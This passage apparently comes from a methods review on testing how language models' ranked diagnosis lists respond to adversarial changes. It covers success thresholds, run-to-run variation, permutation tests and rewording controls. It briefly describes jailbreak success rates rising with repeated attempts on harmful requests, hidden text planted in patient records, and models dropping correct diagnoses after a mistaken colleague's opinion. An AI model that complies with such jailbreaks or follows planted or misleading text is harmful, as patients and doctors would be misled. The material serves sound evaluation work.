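The chance calculation is less reliable for GPT-3.5, because it wrote its answers as text and could have named diseases outside the 24. However, it was trained for the study on the same dataset. If it used only those 24 names, contextual noise caused 55% of the mismatches expected from unrelated lists for the top 5 diagnoses and 78% for the top 15.

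The number of diseases is also slightly uncertain. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) used a version of the dataset with 22. With that number, the average for unrelated lists at top 15 would be 4.77 instead of 5.63, which would raise reordering from 37% to 43% of chance. Reordering would still be ahead of irrelevant symptoms.

A top 15 list drawn from 24 diseases has little clinical meaning. Ahmed classifies six of the 24 as infections and other illnesses with sudden fever, so the top 15 for a patient with a fever must include at least nine conditions from outside that group, perhaps including varicose veins. Changes among these unlikely candidates raise the mismatch count without affecting anything a doctor would act on. The top 5 results are the most useful in this study.

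### What counts as a successful attack

Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier's single answer, because the answer either changes or doesn't. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, point out that a ranked list has no such natural end point, so the tester has to set one. Four definitions are common-sense choices for a list of diagnoses:

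- Any change at all
- A new first diagnosis
- At least a set number of mismatches
- A similarity score below a set value

They can rank two attacks in opposite orders. Suppose a tester tries two attacks on the same ten invented cases, with lists of five, and gets these results:

| Effect on the list | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth diagnosis replaced | 6 cases | 0 cases |
| First two diagnoses swapped | 3 cases | 0 cases |
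| Last three diagnoses replaced | 0 cases | 4 cases |
| First diagnosis replaced | 0 cases | 1 case |
| No change | 1 case | 5 cases |

The attack success rates are then:

| Success threshold | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Any change, including order | 90% | 50% |
| At least one mismatch | 60% | 50% |
| New first diagnosis | 30% | 10% |
| At least two mismatches | 0% | 40% |
| Jaccard similarity below 0.5 | 0% | 40% |
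| Average overlap below 0.75 | 0% | 50% |

Attack A succeeds more often than attack B under the first three definitions, but it never succeeds under the last three. It makes small changes to nearly every list, while attack B makes large changes to fewer lists. Raising the required number of mismatches from one to two is enough to put attack B ahead.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions in AI security testing about which system is safer or which attack is stronger rest on success rates that measure different things. The same problem could easily arise when comparing two papers on diagnosis lists if one counts any change to the list as a success and the other counts only a new first diagnosis.

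Even with one measure, the result can depend heavily on the exact threshold. Burger and colleagues also ran their attacks on word rankings at three similarity thresholds other than 50%. These are the success rates for patients' descriptions of symptoms:

| Measure | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
| Footrule | 18% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| RBO, persistence 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
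| RBO, persistence 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

When success is measured by Jaccard similarity, the same attack almost always fails at a 30% threshold and almost always succeeds at 50%, so a success rate is hard to interpret without its threshold. The lists contained words rather than diagnoses and were often much longer than five items, so these figures wouldn't carry over to a diagnostic test.

With short lists, several thresholds can amount to the same test, so stating the number of mismatches is clearer. For lists of five, a Jaccard similarity below 0.5 and one below 0.6 both require at least two mismatches, while thresholds of 0.3 and 0.4 both require at least three.

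The maximum truncated RBO score depends on the length of the lists, so the same threshold means different things at different lengths. At a persistence of 0.9, lists of five cannot reach a score of 0.5. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, gives the maximum for 16 items as about 0.815, so a threshold of 0.5 is about 61% of that maximum.

### Choosing a threshold that errors don't often reach

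Counting any mismatch as a success catches the loss of a single dangerous diagnosis, but it also counts every false alarm. If the matcher misses 5% of surviving diagnoses, a harmless attack on lists of five will appear to succeed 23% of the time. Requiring two mismatches cuts this to about 2%, but misses attacks that remove only one diagnosis.

The cutoff affects this too, because a longer list has more chances for something to go wrong. With the same 5% error rate, the share of harmless attacks that produce at least one mismatch is:

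| Cutoff | Apparent attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 5% |
| Top 5 | 23% |
| Top 10 | 40% |
| Top 15 | 54% |

"At least one mismatch" is therefore a much easier threshold to reach at top 15 than at top 5, so two studies that use it at different cutoffs aren't comparable. Ordinary variation between runs has the same effect as matching errors, so a tester also needs to know how often two lists from the same unaltered case would reach the threshold.

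The share of cases in which an attack succeeds also depends on the number of attempts. If each altered version of a case has a 20% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries five versions will succeed at least once in 67% of cases. The success rate could correctly be reported as 20% of attempts or 67% of cases, but the second is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

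### Persistence as a soft cutoff

RBO has no sharp cutoff when it covers the full ranking, because the lower ranks lose influence gradually, at a rate set by the persistence p. A diagnosis in the top k counts at its own depth and again at every later depth, so the total weight of the top k ranks is

1 − p^k + (1 − p) × k × [p^k/(k + 1) + p^(k+1)/(k + 2) + …]

The first part, 1 − p^k, is the weight of the comparisons down to depth k. The rest comes from deeper comparisons, which still include the top k diagnoses. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) gives an equivalent formula from Webber and colleagues. It produces these weights:

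| Persistence | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 26% | 52% | 67% | 86% |

At a persistence of 0.9, the top five ranks have 67% of the weight. Comparisons down to depth five account for 41 percentage points of that, and the other 26 come from deeper comparisons, which also include the top five diagnoses.

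Researchers in other fields have chosen the persistence in several ways. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases* compared people's and models' rankings of 13 texts. It set the persistence to about 0.8 to give the top five ranks 86% of the weight, on the assumption that people would put the best texts there. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) derived a value of about 0.9 from data on how often people click each result on a search page. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) reported results at both 0.9 and 0.99, which put about 90% of the weight on the top 13 and top 130 items, respectively.

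The second approach is the best justified because it uses evidence of how people read the list. The equivalent for diagnoses would be data on how many entries clinicians look at. A persistence of 0.9 taken from web search would give a third of the weight to ranks below the fifth, which is hard to defend if the doctor sees only five diagnoses.

When the tester has only five diagnoses and uses the rescaled version of RBO, those five ranks carry all the weight, and persistence determines each rank's share. The first rank has 50% of the weight at a persistence of 0.9, 54% at 0.8 and 71% at 0.5. For the chest-pain lists, rescaled RBO is 0.46, 0.42 and 0.27, respectively. If success means a score below 0.4, the same attack fails at 0.9 and 0.8 but succeeds at 0.5.

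### Fixing the choices in advance

A tester with five cutoffs, four definitions of success and three values of persistence can report one experiment in dozens of ways. Choosing among them after seeing the results can bias the report even if the tester is honest, because each option is defensible on its own.

The best protection against choosing settings to suit the results is to fix one main cutoff, one measure and one success threshold before running the attack, and to publish the reasons. If a diagnostic tool shows a fixed number of diagnoses, that number is the natural main cutoff. For a general comparison of models, five is a sensible default, given Dinc and colleagues' results. A tester who needs data to set the threshold can use a separate group of cases and leave them out of the final results.

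A single cutoff still leaves out information, so it makes sense to report the results at every cutoff. Geneticists already do this when comparing ranked lists of genes. *Meta-analysis of glioblastoma multiforme versus anaplastic astrocytoma identifies robust gene markers*, a study of brain tumours, plots the share of genes that two lists have in common at each cutoff. If the lists share 80 of their top 100 genes, the plot shows 80% at a cutoff of 100.

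*Mining SOM expression portraits* describes the same kind of plot and gives the overlap expected by chance, which is k/n when comparing the top k of n items. For 24 diseases, this is 21% at top 5 and 63% at top 15. An overlap of 63% at top 15 is therefore no better than expected from two random lists, though it could look like reasonable agreement.

The shape of the curve also helps to show what an attack did. These are the mismatch counts for three simple changes to a list of five:

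| Change | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new diagnosis replaces the first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The first diagnosis moves to fifth place | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A new diagnosis replaces the fifth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two changes look the same at top 1, and the first and third look the same at top 5, but the mismatch counts across all cutoffs distinguish all three. Averaging over many cases can hide these patterns, so a table of how many cases had each mismatch count is most useful if it covers every cutoff. For lists of five, the table has only 20 entries, and readers can use it to recalculate the success rate for any mismatch threshold.

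## Separating the attack's effect from ordinary variation

A language model can give two different lists for the same case. If the chest-pain patient's list loses a diagnosis after an attack, the attack may have removed it, or the model might have left it out on that run anyway. Comparing one clean list with one attacked list isn't enough to tell which happened.

A single pair can also miss a real effect. In one of Lopez and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in all 80 runs when working alone, but in 62 of 80 after receiving the mistaken colleague's opinion. A tester who ran that case once in each condition would have had a 77.5% chance of finding the correct diagnosis on both lists and concluding that the opinion did no harm.

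### Why the same text can give different lists

A model writes its list one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. At a low temperature setting, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks others more often. Each choice affects the tokens that follow, so one unusual token near the top can change the rest of the list.

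Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, but the output can still vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that even if the calculation is perfectly repeatable for any one batch, the same request can give a different result in another batch. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), these tiny differences change the chosen token when the top two have nearly equal scores. A list is therefore most likely to change where the model rates two diagnoses almost equally.

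Testers can't always control these settings. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of finding patients' identifying details in medical notes, used models through a cloud service that didn't let users set a seed, the number that fixes the random choices. One of the models, Claude Opus 4.8, also did not accept a temperature setting. Another, Claude Sonnet, ran at temperature zero, but its false alarms ranged from 310 to 329 per trial across five identical trials.

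The provider may also update the model between the clean runs and the attacked ones. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026), a non-medical study, tested whether AI search engines vary more over time than they do between immediate repeats. The sources cited for the same question on consecutive days had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the topic. For repeats within 24 hours it was 0.32 to 0.43, so a day's gap added almost no variation. An update in the middle of a test could still affect the results, so it makes sense to alternate clean and attacked runs rather than finish one set before starting the other.

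### How much current models vary

Recent measurements range from perfect repeatability to frequent differences between runs. In Riasat's gene study, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each picked the same genes in all ten runs of one task. *Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* repeated 39 tasks about medical scans three times and found substantial inconsistencies in 2 tasks for GPT-5.3 and 3 for DeepSeek-R1. Minor differences were more common, appearing in 41.0% of tasks for GPT-5.3 and 43.6% for DeepSeek-R1.

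*Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models five times on each hand X-ray. GPT-5 Pro was right all five times in 46.2% of cases and wrong all five times in 21.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 15.4% and 53.8%. In the remaining cases, nearly a third for each model, the answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong with no change to the input. An attack tested once on those cases could seem to have caused an error that the model often makes without it.

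Overall accuracy can stay stable between runs even when the rankings in individual cases change. In *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, ChatGPT-4, now an old model, received the same prompts repeatedly. The share of cases with the correct diagnosis in the top ten stayed between 69% and 72%. Compared with the initial run, however, the correct diagnosis ranked higher in 63 cases, lower in 56 and the same in 82.

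Repeatability doesn't show that a list is accurate. In the task where all three of Riasat's models repeated their answers perfectly, Claude picked none of the correct genes. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models found that, for four of five prompting styles, ChatGPT-4's repeatability did not differ significantly between cases it diagnosed correctly and cases it diagnosed incorrectly.

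The variation depends so much on the model and the task that testers have to measure it on their own cases instead of using a figure from another study.

### Calculating the excess mismatch

The tester runs the original (clean) case several times and the altered (attacked) case the same number of times. The tester then compares the clean lists with each other. This clean–clean control measures how much the output varies without an attack. Comparing every clean list with every attacked list gives the clean–attacked mismatch. The excess mismatch is the average clean–attacked mismatch minus the average clean–clean mismatch.

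Suppose the tester runs the chest-pain case four times in each condition. All eight lists include acute coronary syndrome, pneumonia and pericarditis. The other two diagnoses vary:

| Run | Clean list | Attacked list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism, costochondritis | Costochondritis, panic attack |
| 2 | Pulmonary embolism, costochondritis | Costochondritis, panic attack |
| 3 | Pulmonary embolism, panic attack | Pulmonary embolism, costochondritis |
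| 4 | Pulmonary embolism, costochondritis | Costochondritis, panic attack |

Four clean lists make six pairs. The third list differs from each of the others by one diagnosis, so the average mismatch between clean lists is 3/6, or 0.50. The 16 pairs of one clean and one attacked list have 13 mismatches in total, an average of 0.81. The excess mismatch is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31, so more than half of the apparent change is ordinary variation. The same steps work for the footrule or any other distance.

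Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of control in a non-adversarial study, *Challenges of Auditing*. They put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the programming interface that researchers normally use. They then compared the clinical concepts in the answers, such as diagnoses, tests and treatments. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.653 between answers from the same route and 0.615 between answers from different routes. Most of the dissimilarity between routes therefore also appeared between repeated answers from the same route. The route accounted for a difference of only 0.038, though this was statistically significant (p = 0.012).

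Their result also means that clean and attacked runs should both use the website or both use the programming interface. Otherwise, the excess mismatch will include the difference between the two.

### When an attack makes the output more consistent

The excess mismatch can be negative even when an attack has an effect. Suppose the last diagnosis on the clean list is costochondritis in 60% of runs and panic attack in 40%, and the attack makes it costochondritis every time. Two clean lists differ in that position 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), but a clean list and an attacked list differ there only 40% of the time. The excess mismatch is 0.40 − 0.48 = −0.08.

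Pu and colleagues' baseline avoids this problem because it averages the variation within both conditions. In the example, the attacked lists never differ from each other, so the baseline is (0.48 + 0) / 2 = 0.24 and the result is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16. For lists of equal length, this version works out as

½ × the sum of (p_i − q_i)² over all diagnoses

where p_i is the share of clean runs that include diagnosis i and q_i is the share of attacked runs that include it. A sum of squares can't be negative, so only chance variation in a small number of runs can push the estimate below zero. Reporting the clean–clean, attacked–attacked and clean–attacked averages lets readers calculate both versions.

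### Testing whether the excess could be chance

An excess of 0.31 from four runs per condition might be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by finding how often randomly shuffling the labels "clean" and "attacked" among the same lists gives an excess at least as large. If the attack has no effect, the labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no systematic difference.

There are 70 ways to label four of the eight chest-pain lists as clean and the other four as attacked. Ten of these, including the real one, give an excess mismatch of 0.31 or more. The p-value is therefore 10/70, or 0.14, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

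More cases make the test stronger. The tester shuffles the labels separately within each case, so that lists for a patient with chest pain never mix with lists for one with a rash, and then averages the excess over all the cases. If every case showed exactly the pattern in the table, the p-value would fall to 0.05 with two cases and 0.03 with three.

With more runs and cases there are too many possible labelings to try them all, so the tester uses a random sample. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the formula

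p = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If 99 out of 9,999 shuffles match or exceed the real result, p is 100/10,000, or 0.01. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the model's outputs rather than the similarity scores between them. Each output contributes to several scores, so the scores are not independent, and shuffling them would give a misleading p-value.

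A tester who tries many attacks is likely to find some significant results by chance. With 20 attacks that have no effect and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025 here. Rauba and colleagues recommend this correction as a default.

### Estimating the size of the effect

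The p-value doesn't measure how large the effect is, so the tester also needs a confidence interval. To get one, the tester can draw cases at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester then calculates the new set's average excess mismatch and repeats the process thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these averages is the confidence interval.

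Suppose an attack always replaces one diagnosis in 4 of 20 cases and has no effect on the other 16, and the clean lists never vary. The average excess is 0.20. Resampling whole cases gives an interval from 0.05 to 0.40, which is wide because the attack affected so few cases.

Resampling pairs of lists instead of whole cases would make the interval too narrow. Four runs per condition in 20 cases make 320 clean–attacked pairs, and treating them as independent would shrink the interval to about 0.16 to 0.24. Running the same 20 cases more often gives a better estimate for those cases but little information about how the attack would work on new patients. Patel also shuffled and resampled whole cases when comparing models' written reasoning, because comparisons that share a case are not independent.

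### Adding a harmless rewording

The clean–clean control measures how much a model's output varies when the text stays the same. But an attack changes the text, and almost any change can affect the output a little, even one with no medical or adversarial content.

In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked an older model, Llama 3 8B, two nearly identical questions about whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. It answered yes about 87% of the time when they wrote "RA Fisher" and 95% of the time when they wrote "R.A. Fisher". With enough runs, this difference will be highly statistically significant, although the change in punctuation means nothing to the person asking. Similarly, a tester who runs each case often enough could find that an attack has a statistically significant effect even if it only moves a comma.

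A model can be repeatable and still react strongly to wording. In Riasat's study, Gemini's answers to each of two versions of a request were highly stable from run to run, but the lists for the two versions barely overlapped. Although the versions were not fully equivalent, since they emphasized slightly different criteria, a clean–clean control alone would not have revealed this sensitivity to wording.

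The second control is therefore a harmless rewording of about the same size as the attack. If the attack replaces ten words in the patient's history, the control should replace about ten words in the same part of the text without changing their medical meaning. If the attack adds a sentence, the control should add an irrelevant one of similar length. The tester runs the reworded case as many times as the original and attacked cases.

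For the chest-pain patient, suppose the mismatch between clean and reworded lists averages 0.70. That is 0.20 above the clean–clean control, while the attack's mismatch was 0.31 above it. Only the difference of 0.11 is evidence that the attack does more than any similar change to the text would.

*Compared to What?* (2026) compares changes in clinical triage questions with both repeated runs of the same text and harmless rewordings, and treats the repeated runs as the weaker test. An effect should at least exceed the ordinary variation between runs, but a tester can attribute it to the specific change only if it also exceeds the effect of a harmless rewording.

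A single rewording may be unusually mild or disruptive, so it is better to use several. Acharyya and colleagues compare the altered question with a set of equivalent ones, and count the alteration's effect as real only if the altered question's answers differ enough from those of every question in the set. This rule protects against false alarms, but with a fixed number of runs per question, adding questions to the set makes a real effect harder to detect.

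The tester also has to confirm that the rewording preserves the original meaning. Embedding similarity is a poor check because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score, as Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*. They instead use a model trained to judge whether one statement implies another, and keep a rewording only if each version implies the other. A language model then checks the results, and a clinical expert audits them.

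*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) instead compares models' triage advice before and after a rewrite only in cases where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same. It recalculates the baseline on those same cases, so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the rewrite with the effect of dropping cases.

Finally, a tester can include a change that should alter the answer, to check that the test can detect one. Rauba and colleagues did this with questions about heart disease risk, changing details that should affect the advice, such as the patient's cholesterol level, as well as details that should not, such as the patient's name. A finding that an attack had no effect is more convincing if the same number of runs was enough to detect the cholesterol change.

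### The patient-sex study has no same-sex control

Tsintsiper and colleagues' non-adversarial comparison of male and female patients shows why the clean–clean control matters, because its design is close to that of an attack test. Clinicians wrote 50 short cases across 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models each gave five diagnoses for a male and a female version of every case, ten times per version, at three temperatures. These are the average Jaccard similarities between the male and female lists:

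| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

The study concludes that changing only the patient's sex often changed the diagnoses. But it reports no same-sex control, such as a comparison of two sets of lists generated from the male version. Because it merged each version's ten runs into one list, the published scores don't show how much the runs varied.

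ChatGPT's fall in similarity from 0.76 to 0.50 is hard to interpret because raising the temperature makes any two lists less alike, including two lists for the same man. If two sets of male lists also had a similarity of 0.50 at temperature 1.0, the patient's sex would have no measurable effect on the similarity. If their similarity were 0.70, sex would account for a drop of 0.20.

The results at temperature 0.2 more strongly suggest a real effect, since the output varies less there and merging ten runs should reduce the variation further. Even so, we can't tell how much of the gap between 0.76 and 1 is due to sex. The statistical tests show, for example, that similarity depends on the model and the temperature, but none of them compares the difference between male and female lists with the difference between two sets of male lists.

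A tester could answer the question using only the original runs. For each case, they would repeatedly shuffle the male and female labels among the 20 lists, merge each group of ten as before, and recalculate the similarity. If the real male–female similarity is lower than nearly all the shuffled ones, the patient's sex probably affects the model's list. Splitting the ten male runs into two groups of five would be a less fair comparison, because merging five runs leaves more random variation than merging ten.

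### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates may not be comparable even if each test has good controls. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

One example comes from jailbreaking, where an attacker tries to get a model to comply with a harmful request. A research team reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its method had 392 attempts at each request and the rival had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 independent attempts 98% of the time. Even if both rates are accurate, they measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method works better.

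Attack success rates for diagnosis lists are comparable only if they use the same cutoff, success threshold, number of attempts per case and attack goal. The goal matters because replacing any diagnosis is easier than putting a chosen one first. If the cases differ, a difference in rates may only show that one set had more doubtful diagnoses.

Whether a measurement is valid depends partly on the test material. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from another study and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. Similarly, if an "attack" adds a real symptom, the model may be right to change its list of diagnoses.

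It also depends on how accurately the tester identifies successes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

(share of real successes detected) × α + (share of failures wrongly counted as successes) × (1 − α)

Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time against each of two models, and the program that matches diagnosis names leads to the correct verdict in 80% of cases for both. For model A, the program detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For model B, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. Model B looks more vulnerable only because the program misses fewer of its successes and wrongly counts more of its failures. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these error rates separately for each model and attack, since overall accuracy can hide such differences.

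### How repeated attempts raise the success rate

If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A 10% chance per try therefore becomes 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, over ten tries:

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |

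The 65% applies only if every case has the same 10% chance per try. If the attack always works on a tenth of the cases and never on the rest, its success rate is 10% however often the attacker tries. So an average of 10% per try can give a rate anywhere from 10% to 65% over ten tries. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models. The average success rate per try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate over 49 tries rose because more requests had at least a small chance of success.

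More tries also make ordinary variation more likely to look like a successful attack. If two lists from the same unaltered case differ enough to count as a success 10% of the time, an attack with no effect could appear to succeed in up to 65% of cases after ten tries. As a control, the tester should therefore rerun the unaltered case as many times as the attack is tried, and count how often at least one of those lists differs enough from the clean one.

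Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old model, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% with around 50 tries. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but most of that 88% might have been possible without an attack.

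Some attackers can try repeatedly, but one who hides text in a patient's record may get only one chance before a doctor reads the list. Publishing the attack's success rate per try for every case lets readers calculate the chance of success in one try or many.

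## Following one diagnosis: the correct answer or the attacker's target

Sometimes a tester wants to follow a single diagnosis instead of comparing whole lists. That diagnosis is usually the reference diagnosis or one that the attacker wants to promote. Following one diagnosis reduces false alarms from matching errors, because the program has to find only one name in each list.

### Measures for a single diagnosis

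Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k on the list. The tester calculates it for the clean and attacked lists and reports the change. The loss rate is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is on the clean list but not on the attacked one.

Other measures use the diagnosis's position in the list. The change in rank is the number of places it moved. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and fifth place 0.2. A diagnosis that isn't listed scores 0.

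These are the results for each diagnosis in the chest-pain example:

| Diagnosis followed | Clean rank | Attacked rank | Change in reciprocal rank | Effect on the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 1 | Missing | −1.00 | Lost |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Pneumonia | 3 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Pericarditis | 4 | 5 | −0.05 | None |
| Costochondritis | 5 | 1 | +0.80 | Entered |
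| Panic attack | Missing | 4 | +0.25 | None |

The same two lists count as a total loss, no change or a large improvement, depending on which disease the patient has.

Reciprocal rank is most sensitive to changes in the first few places. A fall from first to second lowers the score by 0.5, while disappearing from fifth place lowers it by only 0.2. A tester who worries about doctors never considering a diagnosis would probably think the disappearance was worse, so reciprocal rank can't replace the loss rate.

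Following one diagnosis can also make an effect easier to detect. In the four clean and four attacked runs from the earlier excess mismatch calculation, pulmonary embolism was on all four clean lists but only one attacked list. Shuffling the clean and attacked labels gives a drop that large in 5 of the 70 arrangements, a p-value of 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the excess mismatch. The test is fair only if the tester chose the diagnosis before seeing the results.

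### Scoring a diagnosis that is missing

A diagnosis missing from a list has no rank, and leaving that list out of the average can make a harmful attack look helpful. Suppose the reference diagnosis is first in five of ten clean lists and fifth in the other five. An attack removes it from the lists where it was fifth and changes nothing else. Its average rank improves from 3 to 1 because only the five lists that still include it are counted.

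| | Clean lists | Attacked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that include the diagnosis | 100% | 50% |
| Average rank where listed | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Average rank, counting missing as 6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average reciprocal rank | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The diagnosis's average rank among the lists that include it improves from 3 to 1, because the attack removed it from exactly the lists that ranked it lowest. Counting a missing diagnosis as rank 6 makes the average get worse, as it should, but the size of the change depends on that arbitrary choice of rank. If missing counted as rank 11, the attacked average would be 6.0 instead of 3.5.

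If the lists vary in length, a missing diagnosis should get the same rank in all of them, such as 8 when the lists have three to seven entries. If it were ranked one place below the end of each list, a diagnosis missing from a list of three would get a rank of 4, which is better than appearing seventh in a longer list.

### The correct item can stay put while the list changes

A tester who follows only the correct answer may miss most of the changes to the list. *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2022) showed this with software that predicts what a user will choose next, such as a song or a place to visit. The software ranks every available item, about 1,000 in most of the datasets, and the correct answer is the item the user chose next.

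They trained each of four models twice, once on the original data and once after deleting a single random record. They fixed all the random settings, so any difference between the two versions' lists came from the deletion. The deletion was not adversarial, and it changed the training data rather than the input.

The average reciprocal rank of the correct item changed by less than 0.001 for every model; for one, it went from 0.8250 to 0.8241. But the RBO between the old and new lists was mostly between 0.75 and 0.95, and the top-10 Jaccard similarity also fell. Oh and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for ranking the correct item highly, but not for keeping the other items in any particular order.

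The correct item may have moved more than those averages suggest. Oh and colleagues averaged the reciprocal ranks over all test predictions before comparing the two versions, so gains in some could have cancelled losses in others.

The paper gives about 0.5 as the RBO score for two randomly shuffled lists, but at its recommended persistence of 0.9, two random rankings of 1,000 items would score only about 0.01. Plain average overlap over the full ranking would give 0.5. If the published scores were calculated that way, much of the change may have been among items ranked too low for any user to see, though the fall in top-10 similarity suggests that some of it was near the top.

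Whole-list measures, by contrast, can show little change even when the correct diagnosis is lost. If an attack replaces only the correct diagnosis in every list of five, each pair of lists still shares four diagnoses out of five, but the loss rate is 100%.

### How a mistaken colleague affects the correct diagnosis

In their study of clinician input, Lopez and colleagues applied several single-item measures to the same ranked lists. They began with 78 case records published between January 2024 and January 2026 and dropped 17, mainly because the text before the clinicians' discussion did not contain enough information to reach the diagnosis.

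For each of the remaining 61 cases, they prepared an expert opinion from the published discussion, with the correct diagnosis among plausible alternatives. The mistaken opinion was the same list without the correct diagnosis, along with bad advice about what to do next. Each model saw the case alone, with the expert opinion and with the mistaken one. These are the shares of runs in which the correct diagnosis was on the list, for six of the 21 model configurations:

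| Model | Case alone | With mistaken opinion | With expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 27.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 80.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.5% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

The mistaken opinion lowered inclusion by an average of 5.4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The expert opinion raised inclusion in every configuration, by an average of 20.4 points. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could copy it, and the gain therefore doesn't show that the models reasoned better. GPT-4o seems to have followed the clinician whether the opinion was right or mistaken.

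The measures that use rank give similar but not identical results. First-place accuracy fell significantly in 13 of the 21 configurations. The share of lists with the correct diagnosis in the top three fell in all 21, but the average rank of that diagnosis got worse in only 17. The bias described above is one possible reason. If the average covers only lists that include the diagnosis, it improves when the diagnosis drops out of lists where it ranked low.

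An average over cases can hide extreme results. Lopez and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mistaken opinions that real clinicians had written about five other cases. In three of those cases, the correct diagnosis stayed on every list. In another, it was on 162 of 180 lists before the opinion was added and 4 of 180 after.

### More reasoning and familiar cases

Letting a model reason longer before answering helped in some model families. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with no reasoning but 1.7 to 4.4 points at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The Qwen3 model without reasoning lost 11.7 points, compared with 3.9 for the reasoning version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points, with no clear trend as its reasoning budget grew.

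First-place accuracy also improved with more reasoning. For GPT-5, it rose from 43.9% at the minimal setting to 58.0% at the low setting, then levelled off.

The mistaken opinion may have had less effect on some models because the published case was in their training data. Lopez and colleagues compared cases from before and after the end of each model's training data and concluded that older cases had no consistent advantage. But their figures suggest that the opinion did less damage on the older cases. Across the 17 configurations with cases from both periods, it cut inclusion by an average of 0.7 points on the older cases and 5.6 points on the newer ones.

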